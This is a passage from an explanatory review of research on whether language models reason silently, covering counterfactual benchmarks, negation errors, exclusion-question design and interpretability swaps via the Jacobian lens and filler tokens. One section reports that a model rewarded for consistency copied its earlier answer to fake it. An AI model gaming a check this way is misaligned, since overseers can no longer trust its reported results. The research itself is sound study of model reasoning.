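A prompt that guided the models through written causal reasoning raised GPT-4o's score to 75.8% and DeepSeek-V3's to 74.2%. A more elaborate procedure, which made Gemini 1.5 Flash check its conclusions and go back if necessary, raised its score to about 90%. Most of the difficulty was therefore in organising the steps. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

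Many of the questions also need no inference about hidden conditions. The simplest give a single chain of causes and ask whether the last event would occur without the first. Vashishtha and colleagues criticise *CounterBench* for not requiring this inference, since a model with complete information can follow the causal arrows forwards from the changed event. The Blorn question is an exception because the model has to work backwards from Plim.

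### Rewriting a story

CoBe tests newer models on more natural material. Raghavan and colleagues wrote 2,377 short scenarios, averaging 38 words, and asked models to rewrite each one to show what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5.4 Pro produced an acceptable version 55.70% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.71% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.42%. Gemma, a much smaller model with 27 billion parameters, came close, at 48.48%.

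In one scenario, a professor has noticed that the night sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Gemini was asked what would have happened if he had listened to music, and it answered that the sky would have been clear. The clouds should have stayed, because music doesn't affect the weather.

Gemini had followed an association from the story. This was the most common type of mistake across all the models, which often altered events that the hypothetical change could not have affected. The Oswald example involves the same confusion. One would expect a clear sky on a night with music, but the music would not have caused it.

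Other scenarios have less obvious answers. In one, a surgeon sees a fractured thigh bone on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked to rewrite this as if he had recommended physiotherapy, Claude removed the fracture so that the recommendation made sense. In the expected answer, the fracture remains, and the confused staff report the surgeon to the hospital's medical board. The expected answer is right by Pearl's definition, because changing the treatment can't undo the injury. But someone asked to *rewrite* a passage might reasonably think the new story should make sense.

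The researchers tried three wordings of every request and found little difference between them. But all three were requests for a rewritten or illustrated passage, so the comparison doesn't test how the models would have answered a plain question about whether the sky would have been clear. The scoring is also strict. A passage failed if Claude Opus 4.7 judged that it broke any of several criteria, even by keeping a word like "because" where "despite" was needed.

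The experiment shows that association can mislead strong models about what a change would cause. It doesn't isolate what they can work out without writing out their reasoning, because the models wrote whole passages and were not also tested without chain of thought.

### Inferring a hidden number without writing

The clearest evidence that a model can carry out Pearl's steps silently comes from small models trained only on numbers. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, gave each model a list of pairs (x, y) that followed the rule

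y = βx + u

where β was the same for the whole list and u was a hidden number that differed from pair to pair. The prompt then pointed to one of the pairs and supplied a new x. The model had to predict immediately what y would have been for that pair.

Suppose the other pairs suggest that β is 2, and the chosen pair is (3, 7). Then u must be 7 − 2 × 3, or 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1, or 11. A model that ignored the chosen pair could not calculate u, and could at best predict a typical y for an x of 5.

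A 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error once it was given enough pairs, so it must have used the chosen pair. Versions without attention, the mechanism that carries information from one position in the text to another, did no better than always predicting the average. Among models with eight attention heads in total, those with the heads spread over more layers did better.

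The model may never have computed u, though. Subtracting the original equation from the new one removes it:

new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

In the example, this gives 7 + 2 × (5 − 3), which is again 11. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo show that something similar holds for any rule in which the input and output together determine the hidden value. The prediction still depends on intermediate results, such as the estimate of β, so it counts as inference in the operational sense. But a correct answer doesn't prove that the model inferred the hidden condition as a separate step.

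These models were tiny, and the researchers trained them only on this kind of problem. The experiment shows that a language model's architecture can support silent counterfactual inference, but it doesn't show whether large models learn to do it from ordinary text.

### Misreading "not"

A model that fails an exclusion question may have traced every candidate cause correctly and mishandled the word "not". *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (Balepur, Palta and Rudinger, 2023) comes closest to a direct test of such questions. GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon had to pick the incorrect option in multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. Although the models reasoned in writing, they did worse on all four datasets than when they had to pick the correct option.

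Current models have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a "not" into questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The models repeated their answers more often when they were more confident, even though one might expect a model that is sure about Madrid to find it easier to avoid.

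"What is not the capital of Spain?" is such an odd question that a model trained to be helpful might take the "not" for a slip. An exclusion question with four listed options makes the intention much clearer, so models should misread it less often. The finding is still worrying for this kind of test, because a candidate cause that strongly suggests the result is the kind of answer that models fail to reject.

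In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used more natural-sounding sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong next word. Six open models gave the right word the higher probability 92% to 97% of the time without the negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it, where chance would give 50%. Adding "not" did shift the relative probabilities in the right direction for at least 95% of the sentences, but often by too little to change which word was more likely.

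Written reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *LEXam* (2025), a set of questions from law exams, every model did worse on negatively phrased questions, and the drop was especially large for models that reason before answering. However, the negative questions weren't reworded versions of the positive ones, so they may have been harder for other reasons. Including a positive version of each question, like the one about Cyrus and Spain, avoids this uncertainty.

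The wrong answer a model chooses can also help explain why it failed. On the remainder question, a model that answers 12 or 32 may have missed the "not", while one that answers 7 probably picked the odd one out. Another check is to ask the question without the negation, as in "Three of these numbers give 2. Which one gives something else?" If a model's score rises sharply with this wording, most of its mistakes came from the word "not" rather than the arithmetic.

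### One option at a time

An experimenter can also ask about each candidate separately, as in "Would 7 have produced an output of 2?" The model can no longer compare the options, and the questions contain no negation. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random gets all four right only one time in sixteen, compared with one in four for the original question. The original Japanese bar exam questions ask for the right combination of true and false statements, and *JBE-QA* (2025) similarly turns each statement into a separate question.

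The experimenter should test each candidate in a new conversation. If one prompt shows all four and makes clear that exactly one must fail, the chance of guessing correctly goes back up to one in four. The experimenter should also score the four answers as a set, because a model that always answers "yes" gets three out of four right.

Separate questions, however, don't stop a model from answering by association. It could still say "yes" to rain and "no" to drought just because rain goes with wet lawns and drought doesn't, so tests that use separate questions still need lures.

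Yes-or-no answers can also hide what a model has worked out. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that researchers could read the direction of a causal link from a model's internal activity even when its "yes" or "no" did not reflect it. Something similar could explain why GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to nearly every question in *CounterBench*. An experimenter could compare the probability the model assigns to "yes" for each of the four candidates. If that probability is clearly lowest for 23, the model has distinguished the candidates, even if it answers "yes" for all of them.

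### Showing only the options

An experimenter can test whether the answer stands out by itself by showing the options without the question. Anyone who sees "rain, sprinkler, dew, drought" can guess that the answer is drought. With 7, 12, 32 and 23, the natural guess is 7, which is wrong for the remainder question.

This control also catches less obvious clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines legal questions that models can solve from the options alone. In an example from a Ukrainian exam, a wrong option refers to "various" everyday transactions where the civil code has "minor" ones. A model that knows the code can reject this option without seeing the question. Exclusion questions need this control more than most, because their answer differs from the other options by design. If models choose the right option much more than a quarter of the time without seeing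 the question, the set needs better wrong options.

### Reversing the change

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose double counterfactual consistency, a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A model answers a question, answers it again after a hypothetical change, and then answers a third time after a second change that undoes the first. The third answer should match the first.

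The researchers tested six small open models, which wrote out their reasoning. On a well-known set of school maths problems, most of the models were more often accurate than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. But the models also had to reverse the change themselves, and often did so incorrectly in the examples the researchers examined. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from badly reversed questions rather than poor reasoning about the original ones.

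Consistency is also easy to fake. In the standard version, the model writes all three answers in one text, so it can copy its first answer at the end. Lin and colleagues noticed this when they rewarded a model for consistency. They suggest generating the three answers separately and giving each step only the previous answer.

Even when the answers are separated, a model can ignore both changes and consistently answer the original question three times. The experimenter therefore needs to know the middle answer, or at least that it should differ from the first. The experimenter knows this for the two number questions. If the rule changes from remainders to counting digits and back, the answers should be 23, 7 and 23. A model that ignores the changes will answer 23 every time, and one that looks for the odd one out will always answer 7.

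## Checking the question against the model's internal activity

Changing the question tests only indirectly whether an answer depended on an intermediate result. Replacing Scarlett Johansson with Miley Cyrus changes the birth year, but it also changes the name and everything the model associates with it. A more direct test keeps the question the same, replaces the birth year in the model's internal activity, and checks whether the answer changes to match.

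Suppose a model completes the sentence about Cyrus with "Spain", and researchers find traces of 1992 in its internal activity. The model may have retrieved 1992 along with other facts about Cyrus but taken "Spain" from a text about her and the Barcelona Games. If the researchers replace 1992 with 1988 in the internal activity and the answer becomes "South Korea", the model must have used the year. Such a change, called an intervention, requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it to check the scores of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra.

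### Looking for the bridge

Some of the SOCRATES researchers had already searched for both hops in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they checked whether this description of Wonder strengthened the internal trace of his name. To test the second, they strengthened the trace artificially and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the one it gave when the prompt named Wonder. As Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) note in *Reading Between the Dots*, the models identified the bridge, but the evidence for the second hop was weaker.

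Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced the bridge to early layers and the second lookup to later ones. To test whether a model sometimes fails because the bridge appears too late, they copied the activity of a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between ran again with the bridge already available. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

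This is good evidence that the order of the layers causes some failures on well-known facts, although correcting the order had barely helped with facts about invented couples. But 66% is an upper limit, because a question counted as a success if any of the copies worked, and a model answering normally can't try them all.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers must know which part of the model's activity represents a bridge before they can replace it. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A concept such as "spider" usually corresponds to a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. An older method, the logit lens, takes the list from a middle layer and converts it into words as if it had come from the last layer. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers use a different format, so the result is often gibberish.

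In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a better translation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's numbers would affect the numbers in the final layer:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's list for the same token or a later one. The result J_ℓ is a table, called a Jacobian matrix, that records how much each final number changes when each of the layer's numbers changes slightly. The researchers average it over 1,000 ordinary texts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. They then read a layer's activity as follows:

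lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

J_ℓ first translates the layer's numbers into the final layer's format, and "norm" rescales them. The model's own output table, W_U, then turns the result into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer's activity makes the model more likely to say the top-ranked words at some point, though not necessarily next. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

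The article *J-Space* (2026) compares the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" as the top word in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. These results show that the bridge was present in the model, but without an intervention they don't show that the model used it.

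### From spider to ant

Gurnee and colleagues did intervene on a similar prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amount of "spider" in the activity with the amount of "ant":

new h = h + V × (σ(c) − c)

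V holds the two directions, c holds the amount of each, and σ swaps the amounts. To use made-up numbers, if the activity contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then c is (5, 1) and σ(c) is (1, 5). The difference σ(c) − c is (−4, 4), so the formula removes 4 units of "spider", adds 4 of "ant" and leaves everything else unchanged. When the swap was made at every token, the model answered "6".

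The method also works on some calculations. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers replaced 21 with 63, and the model's preferred answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced 42 with 63 instead, the preferred answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so the model must have carried out the remaining steps on the replacement number.

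To find out how often such swaps work, they tried 50 two-hop factual questions, replacing each bridge with a random one from the same category. The model's top answer became the right one for the new bridge in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely disturbing the model would seldom produce that exact answer, so these successes are strong evidence that the models use the bridge. With only 50 questions, however, the 95% confidence intervals are about 40% to 67% for Haiku and 56% to 81% for the larger models, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

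### Could the swap carry the answer with it?

The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", and the direction for "ant" might partly encode "6". Swapping them would then insert the answer directly, so a successful swap would not be evidence of a second lookup.

The timing of the effect can distinguish these possibilities. The researchers swapped either the bridge or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the bridge swap worked only by inserting the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But the bridge swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the bridge before it had worked out the answer.

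Another check tested the same swap on several questions. Replacing the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the answer from Paris to Beijing for the capital, from French to Chinese for the language, and from Europe to Asia for the continent. If the swap worked by inserting answers, the direction for "China" would have to contain all three, and the prompt would have to determine which one the model gave.

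Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, considers a subtler version of the objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might arrive at Paris by combining a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city". It could find both at once, without first identifying France and then looking up its capital. Swapping France for China would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness.

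Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude because of the timing result. But when he and two colleagues repeated the two-hop test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the bridge. He suspects their questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. Ordinary chained questions about countries may have the same problem, as Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggested.

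The Qwen replication succeeded on tests with foreign words and misspellings but failed on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The general method therefore seems sound, but the evidence that the bridge precedes the answer comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

Gurnee and colleagues also asked how much of the bridge's representation the lens captures. For each bridge, they averaged the model's activity over prompts that implied it in different ways and asked different things about it, and then subtracted the average for all the bridges. This gave them a representation built without the lens. They split it into a combination of 25 lens directions, which accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. They call the activity that such small combinations can express the J-space. On 90 two-hop questions,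 they swapped each part separately:

| Part of the bridge swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Original lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder contains most of the variation but has much less effect on the answer. Even its 28% success rate comes mostly from the J-space, because later layers can use the remainder to rebuild the J-space part. When the researchers prevented this, the rate fell to 6%.

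### Which questions depend on the hidden fact

The most useful experiment for anyone writing test questions kept the hidden fact the same and changed what the model had to do with it. Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages, each in a language that the text didn't name. The researchers swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another one, and then compared the model's answers. For a Spanish passage, with Spanish swapped for French, the results were:

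| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | peseta | franc |
| Give the word for "hello" | hola | bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language | yes | yes |

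The passage for the last task contained a French sentence. If the model had compared that sentence with the swapped-in language, it should have found no change. Across all eight passages, the model's answers almost always followed the swap when the question asked for the language or used it to look something up. The swap had little effect on the other two tasks.

The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, but the interventions show that the model depended on this representation of the language only when it had to name the language or look something up with it. To continue the passage, it could rely on other traces of Spanish, including the Spanish words in the text. Someone who only read the activity could have missed this difference.

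The result for the language change is a little less secure than the result for continuing the passage, because a model inclined to agree would also answer "yes", whereas a model can't produce fluent Spanish by default.

These results support the use of chained questions. Asking for a famous author requires the model to identify the passage's language and then a person associated with it, and the answer changed to match the swapped language. Continuing the text also requires sensitivity to the language, but a good continuation wouldn't show that the model had identified the language in a form it could use for anything else. A task's wording alone doesn't reveal whether it depends on the swapped representation. Naming the language depended on it, but spotting a change of language didn't, even though that sounds harder. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will depend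 on the J-space.

The researchers found a similar contrast with a number. Sonnet 4.5 read eleven passages whose lines broke at a regular width, and the hidden fact was the number of characters in a line. In one task, the model continued the passage and had to break the next line in the right place. In another, it stated the number of characters. In a third, it gave only the first letter of that number spelled out. The researchers swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties.

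In one example, the model's stated count changed from 46 to 65 and its answer for the count's first letter changed from F to S, but it broke the line in the same place. The first-letter question is an especially good test because the model never has to write the number. Even so, the lens showed numbers at more places in the text for this question than for the direct one, where they appeared at twenty places. While the model continued the passage, the lens showed no numbers.

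The two experiments show that a researcher who only reads the activity could make opposite mistakes. They could conclude that the model relied on the word "Spanish" to continue the Spanish passage because the word was visible, although the continuation didn't depend on it. They could also conclude that the model broke the line without tracking its length because the character count wasn't visible, although the model needed some measure of that length.

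However, the model has to compute the line's length to break it in the right place, so this is inference in the operational sense, not a shortcut. The experiments therefore distinguish information the model can use for many different tasks from information it uses for one well-practised task, rather than inference from association. A chained question tests for the first, more flexible kind of information.

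### Naming a country and avoiding it

Gurnee and colleagues also tested exclusion questions. They wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet 4.5 either to name the country in the sentence or to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept the 63 items on which the model did well at both tasks, then removed the direction for the implied answer, which was "France" in this example.

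Removing the direction for France from the earlier middle layers hardly affected how well the model named France. But when the model should have named a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. Removing the direction for another item of the same kind had a much smaller effect. Apparently the model can name France without an early representation of it, but needs that representation to rule France out.

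This fits the results on negated questions, in which models often repeat the answer they should avoid. It also suggests that asking a model to avoid an answer can test an internal representation better than asking it to give that answer. But the task is easier than a full exclusion question, because the model only has to avoid one country and can choose almost any other.

### Removing the most active directions

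The researchers also removed many concepts at once, instead of changing just one. At each token, they deleted the ten most active lens directions over a range of layers, but kept the directions for any words the model was likely to say next. They tested Sonnet 4.5 this way on fourteen tasks. Its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero when they deleted directions over the widest range of layers.

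Even after this, the model could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, find answers in a passage, judge whether a review was positive, recognise ungrammatical sentences and pick the odd one out. But its scores on analogies, ciphers, translation, summaries, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below those of an undamaged Haiku 4.5.

The odd-one-out result supports the worry about exclusion questions whose right answer is the option that stands out. A model can evidently solve such a task without the activity that two-hop questions depend on. Repeating the experiment on exclusion questions with and without lures would be worthwhile. Removing the activity would probably harm performance much more when the questions have lures.

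Removing this activity also affected performance on school mathematics problems much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its reasoning. That is what should happen if the activity normally carries the intermediate results that the model doesn't write down.

But the tasks also differ in how the model has to answer. Most of the tasks it could still do offer a choice of answers or contain the answer in the text, while most of those it did worse on require it to produce the answer itself. It also did worse on trivia questions, although many of them need only one fact. The removal may therefore have damaged the recall of specific words as well as the ability to combine facts. Anthropic writes in its summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". That is too sweeping, because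 the model could still do much of its mathematics in writing.

### What a failed swap means

The bridge swap failed on 30% of the 50 questions for Sonnet and Opus. The models may have used a shortcut on those questions, or the swap may have missed the representation they were using.

The calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 shows how this can happen. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number in Sonnet's internal activity had almost no effect on its answer. The answer depends on both numbers, so the model must have added them using activity that the swap didn't change. A failed swap is therefore much weaker evidence against inference than a successful swap is for it. Similarly, a wrong answer to a chained question is weaker evidence than a right one.

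Swaps also failed more often for some kinds of concept than for others. In the experiment that included France and China, the researchers tried 192 swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, and 76 succeeded. Of the 48 country swaps, 42 worked, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the total to 101, so some had failed only because they were too weak. Swaps also tended to fail when the original concept had been only faintly visible through the lens.

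The failures with numbers are inconvenient because number bridges provide some of the best behavioural evidence of hidden reasoning. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them. The successful swaps of 21 and 42 show that the method can work on numbers, but a researcher couldn't rely on it to check a question about palladium and calling codes.

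The lens also has a direction for each token, not for each concept, so it can represent only fragments of a name like "Tchaikovsky", which takes several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried averaging the model's activity just before it would say a given word. When they used this method to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, the model's answer to a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from "Russian" to "German". However, this method sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the bridge.

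Patrick Butlin and three other researchers, who also contributed to the external commentary, point out that the opposite mismatch can also occur, with several directions for one concept. The model may need only one concept of a dog but may have separate directions for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". They therefore distinguish the J-space from the model's actual set of flexible representations, which the J-space may only approximate.

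The experiments on question forms used only eight passages for languages and eleven for character counts. The answers followed the swaps consistently enough to establish the contrast in those two cases, but the experiments don't show how a model handles other hidden facts, such as birth years. The same method could test this with the Cyrus question by swapping 1992 for 1988, if the lens can find a usable direction for a year.

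### Reading the activity at filler tokens

Internal activity can also show whether filler tokens help by giving a model more places to carry out the same steps. Brauer and colleagues tested this on two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by adding dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

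Researchers used the logit lens to follow the intermediate results. Without filler, the results appeared one after another in successive layers where the model had to answer. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared in the same layer order but spread out over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to give an ordinary silent calculation more room rather than turn it into an unwritten chain of thought.

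The activity also helped explain wrong answers. One type of question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The first number typically appeared near the start of the filler and the second appeared later. When DeepSeek answered correctly, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it was wrong, the two numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. In those cases the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them, which nobody could have told from the wrong answer alone.

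To test whether the model used the activity at the filler tokens, Brauer and colleagues copied that activity from one question to another. Suppose one question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the other asks the same about Schubert. Mozart died at 35 and Schubert at 31, so the answers are 128 and 124. If the filler carries the age, copying its activity from the Schubert question to the Mozart question should make the model more likely to answer 124.

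They did this with 500 such pairs. With 100 dots of filler, the answer to the other question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible next tokens, but it became the model's answer only 13% of the time. On 409 pairs of equation problems, it rose from 236th to 15th place and became the model's answer 6.4% of the time. The rise in rank is good evidence that the filler carries specific results, since a general disturbance wouldn't raise the other question's answer in particular. But complete swaps were rare, and most of the changed answers to the equation problems were wrong for both questions. The models probably also use results from outside the filler.

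The researchers then tried to recover the hidden results without knowing them in advance. They collected the most prominent words and numbers at the filler tokens, removed those that appeared for every question, and asked another language model to interpret the list. That model identified the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of cases. When the researchers removed the true results from the list, it could not recover them by guessing from the question type. But all the tasks had a few clearly defined intermediate results, so these rates may not apply to a model that is silently evaluating a plan.
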